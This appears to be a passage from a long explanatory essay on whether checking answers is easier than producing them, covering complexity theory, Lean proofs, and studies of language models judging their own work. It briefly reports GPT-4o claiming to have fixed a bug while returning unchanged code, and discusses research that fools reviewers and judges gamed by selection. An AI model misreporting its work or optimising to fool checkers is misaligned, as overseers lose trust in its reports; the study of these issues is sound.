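Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. A polynomial-time program for 3-SAT would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lies outside P, but most computer scientists believe that some do, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives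 two main reasons for this belief: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed, and finding one would make everything in NP easy. The post adds that neither reason is a proof.

A related belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It held that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables (here, guests). OpenAI refuted it, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so P may still differ from NP. A month later both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because it concerns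 computations that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary programs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the first result and rose to 96% after the second.

Matrix multiplication, though, is an everyday task that now has a proven gap. OpenAI showed in November 2026 that its exponent is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B, therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Checking a proposed product C takes only about n², using a method Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least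 half the time, so a wrong product passes 20 such tests less than once in a million. Checking is faster by a factor of n^0.25, but this is only 10 when n is 10,000, and the repeated tests would cancel out the advantage at that size.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would reveal little about how well a particular language model solves particular puzzles. It would show that every polynomial-time program fails on some 3-SAT puzzles, but those might be rare, or ones nobody needs to solve. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on large practical problems, and Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that the algorithm behind the October result will never beat the method these solvers already use. He also writes that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, for which we would still need P = NP. A proof that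 P = NP, meanwhile, might supply only an algorithm too slow to use.

The theory also describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, whereas an ordinary sudoku always has 81 squares. A model may have learned patterns that solve most published puzzles quickly. The definition of NP also assumes a program that applies the rules without error, but a language model can misread a row or lose count when checking a solution. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap for each kind of puzzle.

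### When judging brings solving with it

Checking whether a given list obeys the rules takes the host one pass through them. Determining whether any list obeys them can be much harder, particularly when the answer is no, because problems in NP are guaranteed to have short evidence only for "yes" answers. One valid list proves that a puzzle has a solution, but whether there is always comparably short evidence that a puzzle has none is another open problem.

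A reliable answer to the second question is also much more useful. Suppose a program can tell whether a set of rules has a solution but never shows one. The host can still get a guest list out of it by adding one condition at a time:

| Question | Answer | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone satisfy the six rules? | Yes | A valid list exists |
| Can they do so with Ana coming? | No | Ana stays home |
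| Without Ana, and with Ben? | Yes | Ben can come |
| Without Ana, and with Ben and Chen? | Yes | Chen can come too |
| Without Ana, and with Ben, Chen and Dana? | No | Dana stays home |

Adding a condition leaves a puzzle of the same kind, so the program can answer every question. Five answers are enough here, and a puzzle with 100 guests needs 101. This procedure, called a search-to-decision reduction, turns the search for a solution into a short series of yes/no decisions. Anyone who can reliably decide whether such puzzles have solutions can therefore also solve them.

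A judge of complete lists provides much less information. If the host proposes "Ana and Dana" and hears only "no", that eliminates one list out of 16. With 100 guests and one valid list, a host relying only on these verdicts would have to try about half of the 10^30 possibilities on average.

The reduction depends on how reliable the program is. If it were right 99% of the time on each question, with independent errors, it would get all 101 answers right only about 36% of the time. The host could at least detect a failure by checking the finished list against the rules.

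Language models build answers in a similar way, one token at a time. If a model could reliably tell whether an unfinished answer can still become a correct one, it could build a correct answer by testing possible next tokens at each step and keeping one that passes. This would not work for a model that can judge only finished answers. The experiments on facts in the previous section offered complete candidates, so a model that accepts "Volvo Buses" might still be unable to confirm that the manufacturer's name begins with V. If it could answer enough questions like this, someone could work out the name from its answers, as in twenty questions, and its failure to recall the name in one attempt would matter much less.

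### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof is the clearest case of an answer that is hard to find and easy to check. Every step must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, so a program can check the proof without understanding the idea behind it. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is therefore a problem in NP, with the proof as the evidence. If P = NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

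Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. In the talk *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes a "small trusted kernel", the part of the software that accepts or rejects each step. Anyone can also export a proof and run it through a checker that someone else wrote. However unreliable the proof's author is, the kernel or checker will reject a bad step.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the mechanical checks he ran on the day of the release. Mathematicians had spent 167 years looking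 for a proof, and one independently written checker accepted the whole of this one in under 28 minutes.

The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library, Mathlib, certified the result together with the wider Lean community. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for doing so. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Machines did nearly all of this work, but vetting the statement required people who know what the Riemann hypothesis is.

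No proof checker can do that step, because it is given only the formal statement. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop* (2026) says the main worry about machine-checked results is that Lean may be verifying a different theorem from the one intended, rather than that Lean has bugs. For example, a version of the hypothesis that mistakenly covered only zeros with a real part above 1 would be easy to prove, because there are no such zeros. Lean would accept the proof even though it would not establish the intended hypothesis.

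For the Riemann hypothesis itself, this danger is small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe writing the formal statement for Mathlib well before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Alpöge's release also proves related results about a wider family of functions, using its own statements. *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, goes through these clause by clause. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would bring in zeros that the hypothesis is not meant to cover. A person still has to read these statements, though they take up about twenty lines rather than 17 million.

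Software has the same problem. De Moura's talk presents a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI system translated into Lean and proved correct. The theorem guarantees that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, but not that the compressed data is smaller. A program that made every file slightly larger could satisfy it, so users still need other evidence, such as tests, that the library compresses anything.

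### The case for a general rule

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the best-known argument that evaluation is easier than generation. His plan was for AI systems to do much of the research on making AI act as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating that research. The plan saves effort only if evaluating the research takes less work than doing it.

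Leike starts with P and NP, then gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies evaluate employees in much less time than the employees spend doing the work. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet in an experiment two committees reached the same decision on 77% of papers.

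That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviewers' agreement was only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since they can share a taste for the same flawed work. Still, 12 hours of reading did produce some signal about 1,000 hours of work, which is enough to support Leike's comparison.

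Jason Wei makes a narrower claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He holds that AI is easy to train on a task to the extent that the task meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

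The last condition matters for the same reason the host's questions do. A judge that reports how many rules a guest list breaks gives some guidance on what to change, while a bare "no" gives almost none.

Wei acknowledges that checking can be as hard as solving, or harder. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years, and a smarter judge can't speed that up much.

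He adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier. An answer key makes checking trivial because somebody has already solved the problem. Someone who has no solution can still write tests, so tests come closer to reducing the total work, although they catch only the errors they cover.

### The case against it

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replies that the appeal to P and NP proves little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show that verification is easier than generation only among problems chosen for easy verification. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial, since an empty program will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

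The example is correct, but it gives the generator and the verifier very different tasks. The generator can pick the easiest program, while the verifier has to handle any program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject anything complicated or ask for a proof of halting. Many websites protect themselves in a similar way. They accept only a simple markup language in which harmful code is hard to write, instead of trying to decide whether arbitrary web code from users is harmless.

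Leike acknowledges some exceptions. For example, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. The difficulty arises because the producer has a key that the checker lacks, and checking becomes easy if the producer shares it. So an answer can be much harder to check on its own than with its evidence.

Some claims have no evidence that is easy to check. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that people often miss bugs in a large program, but that if a second AI system points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it. A single input that makes the program fail is enough to prove that the bug exists. There is usually no such short proof that a program has no bugs, just as one guest list can prove that a puzzle is solvable but not that it is unsolvable. If the second system stops reporting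 bugs, the program may have none left, or the system may be unable to find those that remain.

Checking may be harder when the producer is trying to fool the checker. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another presentation of Leike's plan, objects that rewarding research that looks promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Leike accepts that deliberate flaws may be much harder to find than accidental ones. He also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the code is too dangerous to run.

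A checker can be fooled even when nobody intends to deceive it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had a computer search for a short hidden program using examples of its inputs and outputs. They selected the best of N candidates either by running each one or by using a simple learned judge that scored only surface features, such as which operations appeared. A single random candidate matched 8% of the examples on average. When they selected from 2,048 candidates by running them, the winner matched 83%. With the learned judge, results improved until about 512 candidates and then fell, to 10% at 2,048, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a bad program that happened to score well. In a larger test with many more possible programs, the judge's picks stopped improving but did not get worse.

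Leike's plan doesn't require evaluation to be easier everywhere. It requires reviewers with AI assistance to catch the flaws that matter in alignment research for less effort than doing the research themselves, even when the process that produced it favors work that looks good. His everyday examples support this only in part, because buyers and spectators rarely face flaws that they would never notice. (He mentions food supplements as an exception: most buyers can't test what is in them, and the market is full of poor ones.)

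Wentworth's halting example is enough to refute the general rule. It counts against Leike's plan only if important research resembles a program of unknown origin, in that reviewers can't simply ask for something easier to check. Wei's claim depends on neither point, since it covers only tasks that already have a fast and accurate check. But people still have to establish that a check is accurate, and one that works well on ordinary answers can fail on answers selected for passing it.

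## How the gap varies across mathematics, puzzles, code and writing

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2023 and 2024 and found that most had one on school mathematics but none on sudoku. Complexity theory suggests the gap should be larger on sudoku, since checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in.

### School mathematics

The math problems came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems like the one about Weng's babysitting, and MATH, a harder high-school-level collection. As with the trivia questions, each model filtered 128 of its own answers to each problem. The smallest models solved some problems, but filtering mostly didn't improve their results. For Qwen-2 0.5B (half a billion parameters) and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking them to judge their answers.

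In larger models, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the room for improvement) grew with the computation used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This held when the models wrote a justification and then gave a score out of 10, but with one-word labels some medium-sized models still gained nothing. The researchers conjecture that every doubling of pretraining computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The direction of the trend is more certain than its shape, because some of the lines are based on very few models, only three for Llama-2, and the researchers reported each method at the cutoff that worked best.

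The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. The reason is clear from an experiment in which Qwen-2 models scored each other's GSM8K answers out of 10. The entries are gains in percentage points.

| Generator | Judged by 0.5B | Judged by 1.5B | Judged by 7B | Judged by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
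| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The largest model is by far the best verifier, and its verdicts raise the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points. But it gains only 2.3 points from judging its own answers, less than the 1.5B model gains from judging its own. Larger models are better at verifying, but they also generate better answers, so there are fewer errors to catch.

The gains also shrink down each column. A strong generator makes fewer errors, and its errors may be harder to spot, so either could explain the decline. Song and colleagues favor the second explanation, although most of these numbers would fit both. The negative entries support their view, because having fewer errors to catch could reduce the gain to zero but not below it. When the 0.5B model judged the 72B model's answers, it tended to accept wrong ones more readily than right ones.

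### Sudoku

The sudoku test used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution. To check a finished grid, a model has to confirm that every row, column and two-by-two box contains the digits 1 to 4 and that the given digits haven't changed. The Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved at most 2% of the puzzles per attempt, and filtering their answers by their own verdicts didn't improve this. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%, a gap of 17 points. Only the largest models in the study improved, including Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

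The smaller models' low accuracy doesn't fully explain their failure. A 2% success rate still yields an average of two or three correct grids in 128 attempts at a puzzle, so a competent checker would have had correct grids to find. Even the 72B model was a poor checker compared with a short computer program, since about three-quarters of the grids it kept were wrong.

Song and colleagues suggest, as an untested guess made after the fact, that models see plenty of worked mathematics being checked in their training text and very little sudoku. Whatever the cause, an easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. Once a model can check sudoku even moderately well, the gain is much larger than in mathematics, as the theory would suggest.

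### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, directly measured how well models detect errors. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 2,300 mathematics problems, 1,200 college-level knowledge questions and 900 verbal reasoning problems. They recorded how often each verifier accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. To compare generators fairly, they measured rejections only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

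Verifiers caught a far smaller share of errors when the generator was strong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. If a generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts all its right answers, rejecting 68% of the wrong ones would raise the accuracy of the accepted answers to 82%, and rejecting 17% would raise it to 64%.

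The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of error. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models are more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution reads well. In a larger check, another model found fewer surface errors in solutions from stronger generators.

A good verifier can therefore make up for a weak generator. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

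Verifiers rejected right answers more often as problems got harder, while their success at catching wrong ones followed no clear pattern. Case studies suggest this is because a verifier often works out its own solution and compares it with the one it was given, so if its own answer is wrong, it rejects the right one. On the hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections involved this kind of mistake.

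A verifier's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were better judges in almost direct proportion. A stronger verifier helped least on hard mathematics problems, which the generators most often got wrong. On these, the average of the two rates leveled off near 65% (guessing would give 50%), and replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o brought little improvement.

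### Judges that have to solve the problem first

If a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, its verdict should be reliable only when its own solution is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 new questions by finance professionals and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered them, and experts marked all 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges, trying to pick the right answer from pairs with one right and one wrong.

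The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It separates the questions the judge answered correctly itself from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with an expert's answer to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
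| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Agreement dropped sharply on the questions that a judge couldn't answer. It usually stayed above zero, so most judges had a limited ability to recognize a right answer they hadn't produced. The answers to these questions probably weren't too confusing to mark, since the same judges did well when given a correct answer for comparison (last column). When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer first, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong fell further, from 0.30 to 0.16.

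Many of these questions required both knowing an accounting rule and doing a calculation, so the experiment doesn't separate failed memory from failed reasoning. But it suggests why checking is sometimes no easier than solving. A finance question often has no shortcut like checking a factorization by multiplying the factors, and a model that has to redo the whole calculation to check an answer is likely to repeat its own mistake.

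Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. Both kinds of training used an answer key to determine the reward. The researchers then tested how accurately the models judged another model's solutions.

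| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems did not improve the two smaller models' judgment, though it helped the 7B model's almost as much as training to judge did. The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve (38.4% against 38.9% for the 7B model). It seems that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at judging, but that learning to judge mathematics involves learning to solve problems too.

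### Olympiad proofs and the problem of blanket approval

All these results concern problems with a short final answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, studied whole written solutions, most of them proofs. They collected 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of that year. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps correct.

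Each model also judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than generating, and suggest that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator.

The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion, because a verifier that approves every step has an accuracy equal to the solve rate. To beat the solve rate, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The finding shows only that the models cleared the low bar of doing better than approving everything.

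Pandit and colleagues' error rates for all 200 solutions show how low it is. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates. The final column shows how often the experts approved every step of a solution when the verifier also did.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Steps judged correctly | Accepted solutions that were fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 78% |
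| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 24% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 21% |

Llama 3.3 missed nine in ten wrong steps but still judged 61% of all steps correctly, three points more than it would have scored by approving every step. GPT-5 did much better. Keeping only the solutions it approved would raise the share that are fully correct from 21% to 78%.

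Some of that gain comes from distinguishing stronger solvers from weaker ones. The solutions came from three models, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 were fully correct, so a verifier can do well by rejecting most of Claude's. The figures don't measure how well GPT-5 filters its own proofs. The grading rule also helps the verifier, because after finding the first mistake in a proof, it can mark every step that depends on that mistake as wrong. When the researchers asked only for the first wrong step, GPT-5 located it in 63% of the flawed solutions.

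More reasoning improved the verdicts. On a score that combines the two rates, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B got 61 at low effort and 75 at high effort. A smaller version gained almost nothing from a majority vote over many low-effort verdicts. The researchers suggest that a proof has to be checked in order, so many quick readings can't replace a careful one.

These solutions were all in ordinary prose, so the results don't carry over to formal proofs, where a program can check every step.

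### The reverse gap

A system has a reverse gap when it produces good answers that it can't reliably judge. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) makes the best-known case for such a gap. It argues that people usually have to understand a kind of work before they can do it expertly, whereas a model trains directly on expert work and may learn to imitate it without that understanding.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and paid online workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to choose the right answer from several candidates. For comparison, workers also rated answers written by people and took the multiple-choice version themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people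 at writing answers but lost to them at choosing, and on seven, both models did.

The claim is that a model chooses worse than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model chooses better than it writes. In the same study's image experiments, for example, the systems that picked the right image scored higher than the system that drew the images, but people picked better still. So the finding doesn't contradict the positive gaps in mathematics, which come from comparing a model only with itself.

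The human comparison also has weak points. Different people wrote the reference answers and took the multiple-choice test, so the comparison didn't measure both abilities in the same person. The multiple-choice version of a task is also stricter, because only one candidate counts as right, whereas there may be many written answers that a rater would accept.

The most convincing result comes from a test in which GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article. It was right every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways, while people remained consistently accurate. Since GPT-4 can write acceptable summaries, it can't be relying on the same skill to write them and to choose between them.

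West and colleagues also asked the models questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said they had sketched only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would do even better on their own writing. Many of these errors are failures to read closely, so a model could make them and still judge a story's quality reasonably well.

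Davidson and colleagues respond that these tasks belong to a different class from factual recall and may involve different mechanisms. That seems right, since the results of the experiment with invented drugs would not predict how well a model can tell a faithful summary from a distorted one.

### Code models and their own bugs

Code is a good place to look for a reverse gap, because running a program tests it objectively. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) examined incorrect programs that the model mistook for correct ones and that could pass superficial checks. Models often failed to recognize that these programs were wrong, predict what they would do when run, or repair them. This is partly a selection effect, because the study excluded programs whose faults the model had noticed. GPT-4 was much less prone to these failures than the other models.

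*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce 212 changes to open-source projects. In some cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged but said it was confident it had fixed the bug. Some wrong code also passed a project's tests, so the tests were fallible too.

In other recent work, models err mainly by rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often misjudged correct programs as failing their requirements. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which 12 models current in 2026 reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

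How much the strictness matters depends on how the verifier is used. A programmer would soon stop listening to a reviewer that rejected 59% of good code, but the same reviewer could be an excellent filter. If half the modules are correct, and the reviewer accepts 41% of those and 3.5% of the buggy ones, then 92% of what it accepts is correct. Losing good candidates matters less when a generator can produce many of them. A verifier like Llama 3.3, which approved nearly everything in the olympiad test, would be a poor filter because it would let most wrong answers through.

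### Do the older findings hold for newer models?

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 seem able to judge the kind of code and mathematics they produce, contrary to the broadest version of the reverse gap. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps in olympiad solutions by models of its own class, and nearly all of Mahmud's reviewers caught almost every bug. Weaker models still approve too much incorrect work.

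The evidence is less clear on whether these models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. As far as the published description shows, Mahmud's reviewers had not written the modules they reviewed. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just have been the hardest to spot, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong generators. Krumdick and colleagues have better evidence of bias. On average, their judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. However, those judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and none was as strong as GPT-5.

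None of these newer studies repeats the 2023 tests on dialogue and summaries. Giving current models the same subtly wrong summaries would show whether the fall to 19% was a limitation of GPT-4 or something more lasting. Results in code and mathematics make a large improvement likely, but training that relies on automatic checks may have helped less with summaries, which have no test suite.

### Writing and taste

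Researchers have measured the parts of an aesthetic gap but not the gap itself. On the generating side, West and colleagues found that online workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to those written by people, saying they were longer, more elegant and more informative. Workers who preferred the human answers liked their brevity. These preferences are about short replies and summaries, so they are little evidence about fiction or essays.

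Studies of judging compare models' marks with people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Another model graded their work, and its assessments differed substantially from those of the human examiners. We have some reason to side with the examiners here because they decide what counts as a sound ruling, but no comparable authority decides what counts as a good short story.

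The lack of an agreed standard is the main obstacle. The finance questions in Krumdick and colleagues' study were designed to have unambiguous answers, and the annotators had a reference solution for comparison. Yet across all the study's questions, the three annotations for each answer were unanimous on "correct" or "incorrect" only 54% of the time, and the researchers discarded 14% of the answers as too ambiguous to use. Readers are likely to disagree more about style, so a model that disagrees with one reader may agree with another.

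*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human ratings may not be reliable ground truth, and that judges trained on them inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. If readers reward length, a model trained on their ratings will prefer long answers, and it will appear to judge well when tested against the ratings of similar readers.

A filtering gap can still be defined for writing. A model could write twenty versions of a story and pick the one it judges best, and readers could compare that pick with a random one from the same twenty, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the model's pick more than half the time, the model would have a positive gap relative to those readers. Another group of readers might give a different result, which is a limitation, but the gap is still worth measuring.

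### Results by task

The table lists publication dates, and the models are often a year or more older. The rows on facts are there for comparison.

| Task | Measure | Direction of the gap | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Gain from filtering own answers | Positive for larger models; zero or negative for the smallest with most methods | Song and colleagues, 2025 |
| 4-by-4 sudoku | Gain from filtering own answers | 17 points for Qwen-2 72B; none for the smaller models | Song and colleagues, 2025 |
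| Trivia, own answers | Gain from filtering own answers | About zero | Song and colleagues, 2025 |
| Facts with moderate coverage, answers supplied | Accuracy of verdicts against recall, corrected for guessing | Positive | Davidson and colleagues, 2026 |
| Olympiad solutions | Own steps judged correctly against own steps solved | Positive, but only shows better than blanket approval | Pandit and colleagues, 2025 |
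| Finance and reasoning questions | Agreement with experts on questions the judge got wrong | Weakly positive for most judges; none for Phi 4 | Krumdick and colleagues, 2025 |
| Dialogue, summaries and common sense | Choosing answers against writing them, compared with people | Reverse, relative to people, on 10 of 13 collections | West and colleagues, 2023 |
| A model's own plausible but wrong programs | Recognizing that they are wrong | Reverse for most models; much weaker for GPT-4 | *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, 2024 |
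| Circuit designs | Verdicts on matched correct and buggy modules | Unknown, with no score for generation; most errors were rejections of correct code | Mahmud, in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026 |
| Legal exam answers | Agreement with human examiners | Unknown; marks differed substantially | *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025 |
| Fiction and essays | None with an agreed standard | Unknown | None |

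## What a model can and cannot gain from judging its own answers

A model that filters its own answers well becomes more accurate, but it has to generate and judge many answers to each new question. Training the model on the answers it kept could make the improvement permanent. If the improved model could then judge its own new answers, the process could in principle repeat.

### One round of self-improvement

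In each round, the model answers each training question many times and scores its own answers. A program then discards the low-scoring answers or gives them less weight. Researchers train the model to imitate what remains, and the next round starts from the new model.

Song and colleagues describe two common ways to do the last two steps. In rejection sampling, the program keeps the answers that score above a cutoff and fine-tunes the model on them. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and a penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to the old one. Ideally, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). With β at 0.5, the factor for an answer that scores 1 is about 7.4 times the factor for an answer that scores 0. A smaller β favors high scores more strongly.

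Let f_t be the model in round t and g the verifier. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the new model's accuracy and the accuracy of the reweighted answers it imitates. Then

J(f_(t+1)) − J(f_t) ≥ gap(f_t, g) − ε.

Filtering raises accuracy by the gap, and imperfect imitation changes that gain by at most ε in either direction. In the babysitting example, the gap was 6.7 points, so with an ε of one point the new model would gain between 5.7 and 7.7 points. If the model imitates the filtered answers closely, the gain from one round will be close to the gap.

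Self-training can also raise test scores for reasons unrelated to the model's judgments. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two models gained more in the first round than the generator–verifier gap could explain. They had learned to write their final answers in the format the test required. A higher score after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the model's own judgments helped.

### Sharpening

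*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that this loop can help, even though a model's output contains no information that wasn't already in the model, because a model can contain information that takes a lot of computation to reach. The paper calls any process that shifts a model's probability toward the answers it scores highest itself "sharpening".

The simplest score a model can give its own answer is the log-probability of the whole answer. This score can be useful because a model chooses one token at a time and may not produce its most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, five continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 12%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%.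 A program that always takes the most likely next token will start with A and end with an answer only a third as likely as the best one. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

Best-of-N sampling approximates the search for a model's likeliest answer. Huang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question on six tasks with seven models, and the likeliest sample was often more accurate than the answer produced by choosing the likeliest token at each step. They then fine-tuned some of the models on answers selected this way, which improved the answers those models gave without repeated sampling.

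This works only if the search can find good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected samples succeeds when the model already assigns enough probability to the best answers. They also show that reinforcement learning can succeed when that probability is lower, if it is designed to explore unusual answers.

The score also has to track correctness. On the Volvo question, sharpening by likelihood would make Gemma even more likely to answer "BMW". Training Gemma on scores from Gekhman and colleagues' probe would push it toward "Volvo", but part of that correction would come from outside the model, from the labeled answers used to train the probe.

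### Predicting where the gains will stop

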